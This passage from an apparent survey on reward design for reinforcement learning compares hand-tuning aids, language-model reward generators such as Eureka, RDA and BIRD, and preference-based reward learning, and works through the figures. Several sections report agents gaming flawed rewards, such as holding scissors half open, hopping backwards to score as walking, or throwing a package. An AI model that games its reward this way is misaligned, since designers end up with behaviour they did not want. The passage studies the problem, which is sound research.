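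Follow-up experiments in gridworlds found where the advantage shrinks:

- **Features present:** Separate tuning was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, tuning was easy either way, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem.
- **Number of environments:** It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was still lower overall.
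- **Difficulty of each environment:** When only a narrow range of weights worked in each environment, the improvement in regret was smaller and no longer significant.

The studies made the task easier than real reward design in two ways. Participants saw the path the robot should take and had to find weights that reproduced it, so they never had to decide what they wanted or notice that a behaviour was wrong. The agent also replanned its route from the new weights instead of learning, so participants didn't have to wait for training or work out whether poor behaviour came from a bad reward or from poor learning.

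The formula also assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. An expert who habitually rewards promising states is likely to do so in all of them. If one such reward makes a wrong set of weights three times as likely relative to the right one, five make it 3⁵ = 243 times as likely. The program would then assign more probability to the wrong weights with each new environment.

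### Choosing the next environment

Ratner and colleagues gave people the environments to tune in. A designer normally has to find them, and may not come across the one that exposes a flaw until after deployment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* uses the remaining uncertainty about w* to choose the next environment. It scores each candidate M by its expected information gain:

I(M) = H(w* now) − expected H(w* after the designer writes a reward for M)

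H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example with two weights, suppose all ratios between 4 and 5 are still equally likely. An environment where the best behaviour changes at a ratio of 4.5 would split the possibilities in half and provide one bit of information. One where it changes at 8 would provide none, because the best behaviour there is the same for every remaining ratio. The method therefore looks for environments where the best policy changes within the range of weights that still seem plausible.

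The researchers tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. Over nine rounds with simulated designers, the information-gain method led to significantly lower regret than either. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that earlier rewards had dealt with. By contrast, one useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

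They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or driving too fast. Rewards designed with the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average. This is encouraging, but the researchers report no significance test, and the experts may have known the method or the people behind it.

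The experts also rated how badly the car behaved in each proposed environment. In some of the environments with the worst ratings, the car broke none of the seven rules, so a designer who searched only for rule violations would have missed these environments. In several of them, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

Unlike the salient-contrast display in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, which requires a true score, the information-gain method requires only a set of plausible weights and a simulator, so designers without a task metric can use it too.

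The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each proposal required comparing 64 candidate environments under 500 possible sets of weights, which makes 32,000 planning problems. A fast planner that solved many at once took about four minutes. The fastest neural-network learner in Hungry Thirsty needed three minutes to train an agent, so training one for each problem would take about 67 days on one machine.

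### Matching the aids to known errors

Each of these aids relies on the person to get something right, and this determines which errors it can catch.

| Aid | What the person must be able to do | Error it addresses | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | Rank recorded runs | Misjudging how rewards add up | 11 practitioners in each of two studies |
| Inverse reward design | Write a reward that works where they test it | Leaving out things absent from testing | None |
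| Separate rewards for each environment | Write a reward that works in one environment | Fixing one environment and breaking another | 30 and 60 in the main studies |
| Choosing the next environment | Recognise bad behaviour and correct the reward | Testing in too few environments | 14 robotics experts |

Many of the rewards in the observation study worked only when food and water were in adjacent corners. Choosing the next environment by information gain suits this problem well because it would favour layouts where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, but nobody has tried it in Hungry Thirsty. TAC would reveal the error only if the recorded runs included a layout with food and water farther apart.

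Five other rewards failed even in the easy layouts. TAC has the advantage over inverse reward design here, because people can usually see that an agent that never eats is worse than one that does, whatever numbers they have written. Inverse reward design would wrongly take staying at the water as evidence that the designer wanted the agent there. Its model allows for random mistakes but not for a habit that most experts share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and studies with people as future work.

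None of the aids corrects a false belief about the environment. Someone who wrongly thinks the ground beside a hole is slippery will rank cautious runs higher, write penalties for edges in every environment and see nothing wrong when a robot takes a long detour.

The aids reduce the risk of tuning a reward to one learner. TAC needs only the returns of saved runs, and the other methods mostly use planners that find nearly optimal behaviour. For the same reason, they can't show that a reward is too sparse to learn from, as it was for the lander rewarded only for landing safely. The designer still has to train an agent to find that out, preferably with more than one learner.

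## Comparisons with automated reward design

Automated reward design uses a program to set the reward weights, a job that the aids described so far leave to a person. Most published comparisons report that the program does better, but only one of those discussed here tested it against a person who was tuning weights during the comparison.

### Reward design as a search problem

When Singh and colleagues searched through Hungry Thirsty rewards in 2009, they judged each candidate by how well the resulting agent did at the task. Later work calls this the reward design problem and writes it as

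R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡

𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer allows. A_M(R) is the policy that learner A produces when it trains on reward R in environment M, and F is the score of that policy, usually the task metric. E averages over randomness in training. In Hungry Thirsty, each reward in 𝓡 is a list of four numbers, and F counts the steps on which the agent is fed. The formula doesn't include the return, so a reward doesn't score higher for being easy to collect. Because the score depends on the learner, the best reward for one learner may be overfit to it.

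A program can evaluate F only by training an agent, which makes exhaustive search slow. Singh and colleagues had only four numbers to set, but trying ten values for each of the eight lunar-lander weights would take 100 million training runs, or about 570 years on one machine at three minutes per run. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later methods evolved small reward programs or tuned the weights of terms people had defined. Language models made the search more practical because they can write a plausible reward from a task description, so the search doesn't start from random numbers.

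*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known system of this kind. Eureka gives a language model the task description and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The model writes 16 rewards, and the system trains an agent on each. It returns the reward with the best task score to the model, with a record of how the value of each reward term changed during training, and the model writes 16 new versions. Eureka runs five independent searches of five rounds each, generating 400 rewards per task, while the experts in the observation study tried an average of 4.1.

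Both the revisions and the record of reward terms seem to improve performance. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 rewards written at once, and replacing the record with the task score alone reduced the average normalised score by 28.6%.

### How the Reward Design Agent revises a reward

Eureka needs a program that calculates the task score, and that score may leave out how the agent did the task. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

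1. The model splits a written instruction into subtasks.
2. It writes several rewards, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward and records videos of several runs, along with the value of each term.
4. For every run, the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score.
5. The system averages the scores, summarises recurring failures and selects the reward with the highest average.
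6. The model rewrites any unclear subtasks, then writes a new set of rewards based on the selected one and its failures.

In one example, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid delivered the package by leaning its torso against it. The model gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the package, citing weak hand contact, and concluded that the reward for forward motion outweighed the reward for contact.

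The revised reward multiplied forward motion by the contact value of the hand that was pressing less. If the left hand has a contact value of 1 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.5 but the lower value is 0, so pushing with only the left hand earns nothing. Changing the weights couldn't have had quite the same effect, because a weighted sum of separate terms still gives a reward when the package moves forward with no hands on it.

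Early in the search, the humanoid already delivered the package reliably, but its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward.

### A language model and an expert tune the same car

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model, OpenAI's o3, with a human expert. Each set the reward weights for a simulated racing car on four terms: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track. The goal was to complete laps quickly without leaving the road.

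Each side guessed an initial set of weights and revised it five times. For every set, the researchers trained five agents with different random seeds and tested each on 50 episodes. They then gave each side the results and all earlier weights as text, but no video.

| Round | Language model: laps completed | Expert: laps completed | Expert's weight on leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% | −1 |
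| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | −1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | −10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | −20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | −50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | −100 |

The expert kept the weight on speed at 1 throughout. In round 1 they added a weight of 1 for alignment with the track, and after that they changed only the penalty for leaving the road.

The language model improved much faster at first, but the expert found the better reward. Afonso and colleagues treat the expert's collapse in round 5 as an example of how brittle manual tuning can be, though anyone training a car for actual use would have gone back to the weights from round 4. The expert's successful laps in round 4 averaged 850 steps, almost the same as the model's 855 in round 5, so the expert's advantage was in reliability, not speed.

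The collapse also shows how much a single training run can mislead a designer. The five agents in round 5 completed an average of 13 laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68. Only one set of whole numbers fits those figures: one agent completed all 50 laps, another completed 15 and the other three completed none. A designer who trained one agent with a penalty of 100 would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing it complete every lap. The car ran out of time in 52% of the test episodes, possibly because the large penalty had taught some agents to drive very slowly or stop.

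The comparison is fair in that both sides had the same information and number of attempts, but it involves only one expert, one sequence of proposals from the model and one track. It also ruled out watching the trained agent, the check that practitioners in the survey used most. The expert may also have had misleading figures. The example prompt in the appendix gives identical statistics for penalties of 10 and 20, although the main results show that 20 worked better.

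### Comparisons with rewards that nobody was tuning

In the other comparisons, "human" usually means the hand-written reward that comes with a benchmark. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the hand-written reward on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

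In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a language model write rewards for 17 robot-arm tasks. On 13 of them, agents learned about as well as with the reference reward, or better.

RDA's comparison covers 16 tasks, 12 with robots at a table and four with a whole humanoid:

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
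| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reference reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The people who wrote these reference rewards worked under different conditions from RDA. In each search, RDA trained 20 policies for a tabletop task or 40 for a humanoid task, then kept the best reward it found. Nobody revised the reference rewards in response to those results. RDA's performance also depends heavily on how many rewards it can try. In a test on two of the tasks, eight candidates per round gave a success rate of 1.0 and an alignment score of 0.84. With one candidate per round, which is closer to how a person works, success fell to 0.20 and alignment to 0.46.

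The alignment scores especially disadvantage the reference rewards. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions because the benchmark had none, so the designers of the reference rewards never saw the wording that a second vision-language model used to score their agents. RDA, however, received that wording and optimised for the judgement of a similar model. The success rates are better evidence because they come from the benchmark's own test of whether the agent completed the task.

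The learner's settings partly favour the human-written rewards. Xie and colleagues tuned the settings to make these rewards perform as well as possible, then used the same settings for the generated ones. Ma and colleagues also used settings that suited the human-written rewards. The generated rewards still did well, so a learner chosen to suit them can't explain their success.

Whether the unequal budgets matter depends on the question. A company deciding how to train a robot can reasonably count the ability to test 400 rewards as an advantage of automation, since no person could review them all carefully. But the results don't show that a language model writes better rewards than an expert who can also test and revise them. Testing that would require giving both the same number of training runs, as in the racing study, and ideally letting the expert watch the agents.

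### Six automated methods under the same budget

Automated methods are also hard to compare with one another, because their developers use different tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduced a benchmark, BIRD, to compare them fairly. It tested six methods on 21 robotics tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, and the sixth tried one at a time.

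REvolve was the strongest method overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The method that tested one reward at a time used about a tenth of the training, yet did less badly than the researchers expected.

Of the 30 design choices mentioned earlier, these four clearly helped:

- **Checkpoint:** For each reward, evaluate the version of the agent that earned the highest return during training, which may not be the last one.
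- **Feedback:** Give the language model a summary of the results.
- **Score:** Rank rewards by task success.
- **History:** Include the last four exchanges in the prompt.

Adding advice on reward engineering to the prompt didn't clearly help, and neither did including the environment's source code. Thirty tests would be expected to produce about one false improvement by chance, so one of the few improvements found may not be real.

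The researchers also found that later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. They think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. If so, much of the language model's work is the same tuning that people do by hand.

Changes in the rewards were measured with a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and the scale of the reward. It is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods tested produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference reward. Over five rounds, the average distance increased slightly for every method and was almost uncorrelated with the agents' performance. The search therefore found other rewards that worked rather than gradually converging on the human one.

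Revising rewards also matters less on easy tasks. With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all the rewards at once or in several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. A designer who already has a reward that nearly works may gain little from an elaborate revision loop.

BIRD still depends partly on human reward design. On three of its four groups of tasks, the methods that used a numerical score ranked their candidates by return under the reference reward, which a person had written, although the language model never received that reward's code.

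### How often generated rewards fail

A search can produce many bad rewards and still end with a good one. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted two kinds of failure among the rewards that automated systems generated for 20 tasks with robot hands:

| System | Return and success both stay near zero | High return but the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
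| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the language model added a reward for the pot's upward speed. That signal was so noisy that the agent failed to learn. In another task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The reward included a term for how open the scissors were, so the agent held them slightly open and kept collecting that reward. The reward that kept an agent at the water in the observation study failed in much the same way.

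Adding the two columns gives a failure rate of 31.6% for Eureka. If each reward failed independently at that rate, the chance that all 16 in a round would fail is about one in 100 million. But the rewards come from the same language model and may contain the same mistake, so the risk is higher. A search can discard these failures only if its score detects them. A score that measured how open the scissors were might reward the same trick.

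The rates are rough. Yang and colleagues don't say how many rewards they examined or exactly what counted as each kind of failure. They were also promoting a new system meant to prevent such failures, and they give no comparable rates for it or for rewards that people write.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents trained on generated rewards follow instructions about how to do a task. In a cooking game, the agent had to make a salad and chop the ingredients in a particular order. Of 24 ordinary rewards written by a language model, 10 produced agents that made the salad, but only one of those 10 led to the right chopping order. When the model could attach rewards directly to subtasks such as "chop onion", 14 rewards produced agents that made the salad, and 13 of those led to the right order.

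Some instructions can't be expressed by an ordinary reward. In one household task, the agent had to alternate between delivering apples and eggs, but the state didn't include which it had delivered last. The language model often used variables that didn't exist or tried to infer the last delivery from the agent's location. Like the robot that must wash a pan before cooking, this agent needs a record of what it has done, and automated search doesn't remove that need.

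### High scores for strange or harmful behaviour

Two of the researchers behind BIRD rated 257 video clips of trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, they judged whether the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally.

Of the 75 clips with high ratings for completion, 11 had low ratings for naturalness. The problem was worse on the humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. Only nine of the 67 clips reached 75% of the target for the reference reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The reference reward was therefore flawed, and a better search would only have found more ways to exploit it.

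The raters' judgements of completion had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 for robot arms, 0.36 for robots caring for patients, and 0.26 for humanoids. A camera may not show whether a tool is touching the right spot, how fast an awkwardly moving humanoid is going, or how much force a robot is applying, as in the earlier case of the care robot.

A vision-language model has the same difficulty. In BIRD, the model that judged videos received 20 evenly spaced frames from each run. On a task of 1,000 steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, so the model could easily miss a brief, violent contact. For agents with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings were off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. These errors are differences from the benchmark score, which was itself unreliable on some tasks, so they may partly reflect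 flaws in the benchmark.

The researchers recommend giving the judge measurements such as speed when what matters isn't visible. RDA already does this to some extent. It had logged contact values as well as the video when it detected that the humanoid was leaning on the package. This only works if someone has thought to record the right measurement.

Two raters are too few to represent what people want, and both were involved in the research. They agreed much more closely on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). Still, few people would accept hopping backwards as walking, so the examples are convincing evidence that behaviour can be bad despite a high score, even if 11 in 75 is a poor estimate of how often this happens.

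### Human errors that automation removes and inherits

Automated reward design helps most with errors caused by too little testing. An automated search can test the plain task metric alongside shaped rewards, which experts with only an hour had little time to do. It can also keep the best reward it has found, whereas people seemed to favour the latest version when they accepted harmful updates. A lucky training run can still make a reward look better than it is, so the final reward should be tested again with new agents.

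Automated search makes misjudging how rewards add up less dangerous, though language models clearly make this mistake too. Someone who only read the scissors reward would have missed its flaw, but a search that measured whether the trained agent had completed the task would have rejected it. The drawback is computing time. Yang and colleagues report that one round of search took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

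Other errors persist under automated search. If every training run puts food and water in adjacent corners, the search is as likely as a person to choose rewards that fail when they are in opposite corners. It also tunes the reward to one learner, perhaps more thoroughly than a person would. And if the score leaves out something the designer cares about, the search does not select for it. Eureka's humanoid, for example, threw the package instead of pushing it, and this counted as a successful delivery.

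Access to the simulator's code may correct some false beliefs about how the environment works, but it can't correct a mistaken instruction. BIRD's own benchmark contained inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome from the automated judge. People discovered the camera problem only by watching the videos.

People therefore still have to describe the task, choose the score, decide which measurements the program can use and check whether the final behaviour is acceptable. They also design the search itself, which can take the same trial and error as designing rewards. BIRD produced a better version of RDA by trying 24 configurations on four tasks and keeping the changes that seemed to help.

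People's knowledge of the task can also help the search. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human-written reference reward instead of from scratch, the result was better than either Eureka or the reference reward alone on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward. This is plausible, but any reasonable starting reward might have helped, and they didn't test one from another source.

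### People who judge while a program writes

Some systems write the reward automatically but leave a person to judge the resulting behavior. In Text2Reward, a user watches videos of the trained agent and says in ordinary language what went wrong, and a language model rewrites the reward, so the user doesn't need to know how to program. For example, when asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system first trained it to lie on its back. The user replied that its torso should be the other way up, and the robot lay down correctly after the next revision.

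On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the language model was first given an example reward from another task, and by less when it wasn't. Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves. They used only the video and the learning curve, as users would, but they knew much more about robots and rewards than the general users they had in mind.

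Ma and colleagues tried a similar approach with a running humanoid, using written comments in place of Eureka's automatic record. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent shaped by comments because of its steadier gait, even though it ran a little more slowly and would have ranked lower on a score based on speed.

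Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that without human feedback, automated design needs a task score to judge candidate rewards, and a good score may be as hard to write as a good reward. This is true of comfortable driving, their main example, but less so of tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it is easy to count the steps on which an agent is fed, even if some learners struggle to learn from that count.

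In REvolve, people watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one and tick boxes to show what they liked or disliked. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. A reward gains points when people prefer the agent trained with it to another agent, and gains more if the other agent's reward had a higher rating. The language model then changes one part of a highly rated reward or combines parts of two, with the ticked comments in its prompt. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and adds a new one to a group if its rating is at least the group's average, so it can keep a promising but imperfect reward.

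Comparing every pair among 16 agents would mean watching 120 pairs of clips, or more than two hours of video, although ratings can work with fewer comparisons. REvolve's strong results in BIRD don't show whether human comparisons are worth the time, because that test used a numerical score instead of human choices.

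## Comparisons with learning rewards from preferences

REvolve uses people's choices between clips only to rank rewards that a language model has already written, whereas preference-based reward learning uses the same kind of choice to set the reward itself.

### From choices to weights

Most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Suppose two clips have returns G₁ and G₂ under the reward that expresses what the person wants. The model assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

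P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

If the two clips have returns of 3 and 1, the probability that the person picks the better one is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so they pick the worse clip about one time in eight. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the difference in returns to 20, and the person almost never picks the worse clip. The size of the weights, which has no effect on the best policy, therefore represents how consistent the person is.

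The program doesn't know the true returns. It starts with some weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

In the example above, choosing the better clip adds 0.13 to the loss and choosing the worse one adds 2.13. With a linear reward, each adjustment for a single choice has a simple form:

w_new = w + η(1 − P)(Φ_chosen − Φ_rejected)

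Φ denotes a clip's feature totals, P is the probability of the person's choice under the current weights, and η is the step size. The weights move towards the features of the chosen clip and away from those of the rejected one, and they move further when P is lower.

P25's Hungry Thirsty reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], shows what one choice can do. With the food five steps away, ten round trips have a return of 51.5 under this reward and staying at the water has a return of 60. The model therefore gives a preference for the round trips a probability of only 0.02%. If a person chooses them anyway, one adjustment with η = 0.0005 has these effects:

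| Condition | Steps in ten round trips | Steps when staying | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 50 | 0 | −1 | −0.975 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 50 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Fed and thirsty | 10 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.345 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 90 | 0 | 1 | 1.045 |

The round trips now have a return of 53.1, compared with 45 for staying. The largest change is to the number P25 had set too high, and nobody had to identify it as the problem. But the choice also made being hungry and thirsty slightly less bad, only because the better run contained more time in that state. With the food nine steps away, staying at the water still earns more under the new weights (6.3 against 2.3 over the 28 steps of a round trip). The program would need a comparison from that layout to find the error.

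Choosing between two clips is easier than writing reward values. Participants in Rani and colleagues' study were much better at recognising what behaviour a reward would produce than at writing a reward. But each choice provides at most one bit of information. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard method needs over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward.

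### Learned and hand-set weights for the same lander

Only one study discussed here compares learned weights with weights people set by hand for the same task. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used the lunar lander task and the same eight features from its user study, and fitted the weights to the expert's 148 choices between clips.

| Source of the weights | Landing success |
|---|---|
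| Lunar Lander's standard reward | 1.00 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.70 |
| Set by hand with TAC | 0.63 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.50 |
| Set by hand without TAC | 0.20 |

Rewards learned with Soft-TAC, a new loss function, did significantly better than rewards people tuned by hand without a TAC score. Their advantages over rewards tuned with the score and rewards learned with cross-entropy could easily be due to chance. The result supports learning as a reasonable substitute for tuning, but the program used all 148 choices, while the participants saw only 15 of the pairs. The researchers also searched for good learning rates and batch sizes, and the hand-tuning groups were small. Agents trained on the standard reward landed every time, so the eight features were sufficient and the failures came from the weights.

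### How Soft-TAC turns a score into a loss

TAC, which measures how well a reward ranks clips as a person does, would be a natural thing to maximise. But it stays flat as the weights change and then jumps when a pair of clips changes order, so a program that adjusts weights in small steps gets no sense of direction. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

score = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

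loss = 1 − score

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 otherwise. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. As α grows, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the score approaches ordinary TAC without ties.

Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats a choice that the current weights get badly wrong. The gradient of cross-entropy is nearly at its maximum for such a choice, whereas the Soft-TAC loss is almost flat, so the choice has little influence on the weights. This is useful when the person made a mistake or judged by something that the features leave out.

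It can also be a weakness. In the example above, P25's weights rank the two runs wrongly by 8.5 points. With α = 1, Soft-TAC's gradient would be less than a millionth of cross-entropy's, so the correction would have almost no effect. With α = 0.1, it would be about a twentieth. A program that starts from confidently wrong weights therefore needs a suitable α, or the choices that would correct those weights may have little effect.

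*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proves two results for very large α. If the choices contain no errors and some available reward can rank every pair correctly, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that do so. Errors don't change the best reward either, provided the person is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. To see why, write t for the tanh term when the label is correct. A person who errs with probability e produces an average loss of

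(1 − e)(1 − t) + e(1 + t) = 1 − (1 − 2e)t

Increasing t still lowers the loss as long as e is below one half, which cross-entropy does not guarantee. In practice, training needs a moderate α because the curve is flat almost everywhere when α is very large.

The losses differed most clearly in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game. The researchers fixed every weight except the one on progress along the track, and fitted that weight to 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always preferred. They then trained agents to drive 552 cars.

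| | Default reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Average lap time (seconds) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Incomplete laps | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

Some comparisons were inconsistent with any weight on progress. Under cross-entropy, they offset the other comparisons and the weight stopped at 0.5, but they had little effect under Soft-TAC. The answers came from lap times, so this tests the loss functions and not people's judgement. A designer who wanted a faster car might have tried a larger weight by hand.

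Soft-TAC also learned weights for aggressive and timid driving from 118 comparisons, which the researchers labelled using measures such as collisions. The aggressive agents left the track more often but didn't finish significantly higher than agents trained on the default reward.

Two further tests used choices derived from people's ratings, with a neural network in place of weighted features. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, Soft-TAC had an average return of −23.3 and cross-entropy −30.6, a difference just short of statistical significance. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, they were about equal (1,011 and 991). Agents trained on the benchmark's own rewards scored −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper. This comparison favours the benchmark rewards because they were also used to calculate the scores, but the learned rewards still produced much lower returns despite thousands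 of pairs from each annotator.

### Exploring a map of behaviours

Answering hundreds of questions about pairs of clips is tedious, and the user can't ask to see anything else. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2024) replaces the questions with a map of behaviours. The system first trains one policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so it can show the behaviour for any weights without retraining. It then generates many behaviours and plots similar ones close together. The user selects a cluster, watches sample videos and sees which weights produced them.

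In one example, the user wants a two-legged robot to do the splits. The four reward terms are the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The largest cluster puts most weight on the last two terms, and its robots keep their bodies straight and fall over. A second cluster puts more weight on the first two and contains attempts at the splits. The user filters out runs that end with the torso on the ground or with bent legs, and arrives at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

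This method combines the two routes, since the user judges behaviour but can also see the weights. The evaluation, however, involved no people. Simulated users searched for a target among 200 random points on a flat map. Utility was 1 minus the normalised distance between the target and the point they found. After about 15 queries, the averages were:

| Model of the user | Map | Pairwise choice | Ranking | Clustering |
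|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Mistakes likelier for close choices | 0.972 | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.919 |

Much of this advantage comes from the set-up. A user who correctly picks the better half of the map each time can isolate one of 200 points in eight choices. The pairwise method compares the current winner with one new point each time, so 15 questions cover only 16 points, and a statistical model estimates the rest. The simulation also assumes that the map places similar behaviours together and that the user can judge the average quality of a whole cluster. A person would have to watch several videos to judge a cluster, so one query on the map may take much longer than choosing between two clips.

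### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues tested a related idea with people. Their interface arranges up to about 200 clips in a branching chart, with similar behaviours on the same branch. The user compares two groups at once, and the program turns the answer into several pairwise preferences. Comparing a group of eight clips with a group of five yields eight pairs, enough to include every clip. Using all 40 possible pairs often led to policies that got stuck in poor behaviour.

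The interface also lets users choose which behaviors to compare, which matters because obvious comparisons can teach the wrong behavior. If a user only tells a walking robot that standing is better than lying down, it learns to stand still. The user also needs to rank crawling forward above lying still.

The researchers first simulated three kinds of user on six tasks, with five runs of each. One compared pairs of clips chosen by the program, one compared groups of clips chosen by the program, and one explored the clips and chose the groups itself. Agents trained with the exploring user had an average normalised reward 69% higher than those trained with the pairwise user, a significant difference. Comparing groups without exploring gave a 41% improvement, which wasn't significant.

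Part of the benefit came from more data. The pairwise user supplied 400 preferences on average, the exploring groupwise user 690 and the other groupwise user 1,209. When all three supplied the same number, the groupwise user without exploration did significantly worse than the pairwise user. The exploring user still had the highest average, but its lead over the pairwise user was no longer significant. This simulated user chose its groups using their true average rewards, which a person would have to estimate by watching.

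The study with people had ten participants, all with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each taught the one-legged Hopper to move right, spending 21 minutes with each interface. They gave 86.7% more preferences when comparing groups than when comparing pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The agents earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Comparing groups produced the better agent in seven of the ten sessions, but the sample was too small for Kompatscher and colleagues to claim a significant difference. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's summary, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, gives the improvement as "up to 60%", although 61% was the average difference.

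Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent found the interface more mentally demanding than choosing between two clips. A wrong answer also does more damage because it can mislabel several pairs at once.

### Cutting the space of weights

Another way to save effort is to ask more informative questions. With a linear reward, a preference for run A over run B means that w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0, which puts the weights on one side of a flat border, like the borders between policies in the theory section. Shi and Knox use a series of these borders to narrow down the weights, constructing each pair of runs so that its border passes near the middle of the remaining region.

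Suppose a delivery service values dollars saved and minutes saved, with a positive weight on each. The two weights form an arrow from the origin of a graph, with the dollar weight on the horizontal axis and the minute weight on the vertical axis. Only the arrow's direction matters, and it can point anywhere between 0 and 90 degrees.

1. Ask whether the person would rather save one dollar or one minute. If they choose the minute, the arrow must point above 45 degrees.
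2. The middle of what remains is 67.5 degrees, where a minute is worth $2.41. Ask whether they would rather save $2.41 or one minute. If they choose the money, the arrow lies between 45 and 67.5 degrees, so a minute is worth between $1 and $2.41.
3. The next border is at 56.25 degrees, or about $1.50 a minute, and so on.

Seven answers narrow the direction to 0.7 degrees. With more weights, the region is a many-sided cone and a cut may not halve it exactly, but existing methods need at most O(n log κ) questions. Here n is the number of weights and κ = nR/ε, where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. For the lander's eight weights with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 800 and n log₂ κ is about 77. Halving ε raises this only to about 85. The actual number of questions is some constant multiple of these figures.

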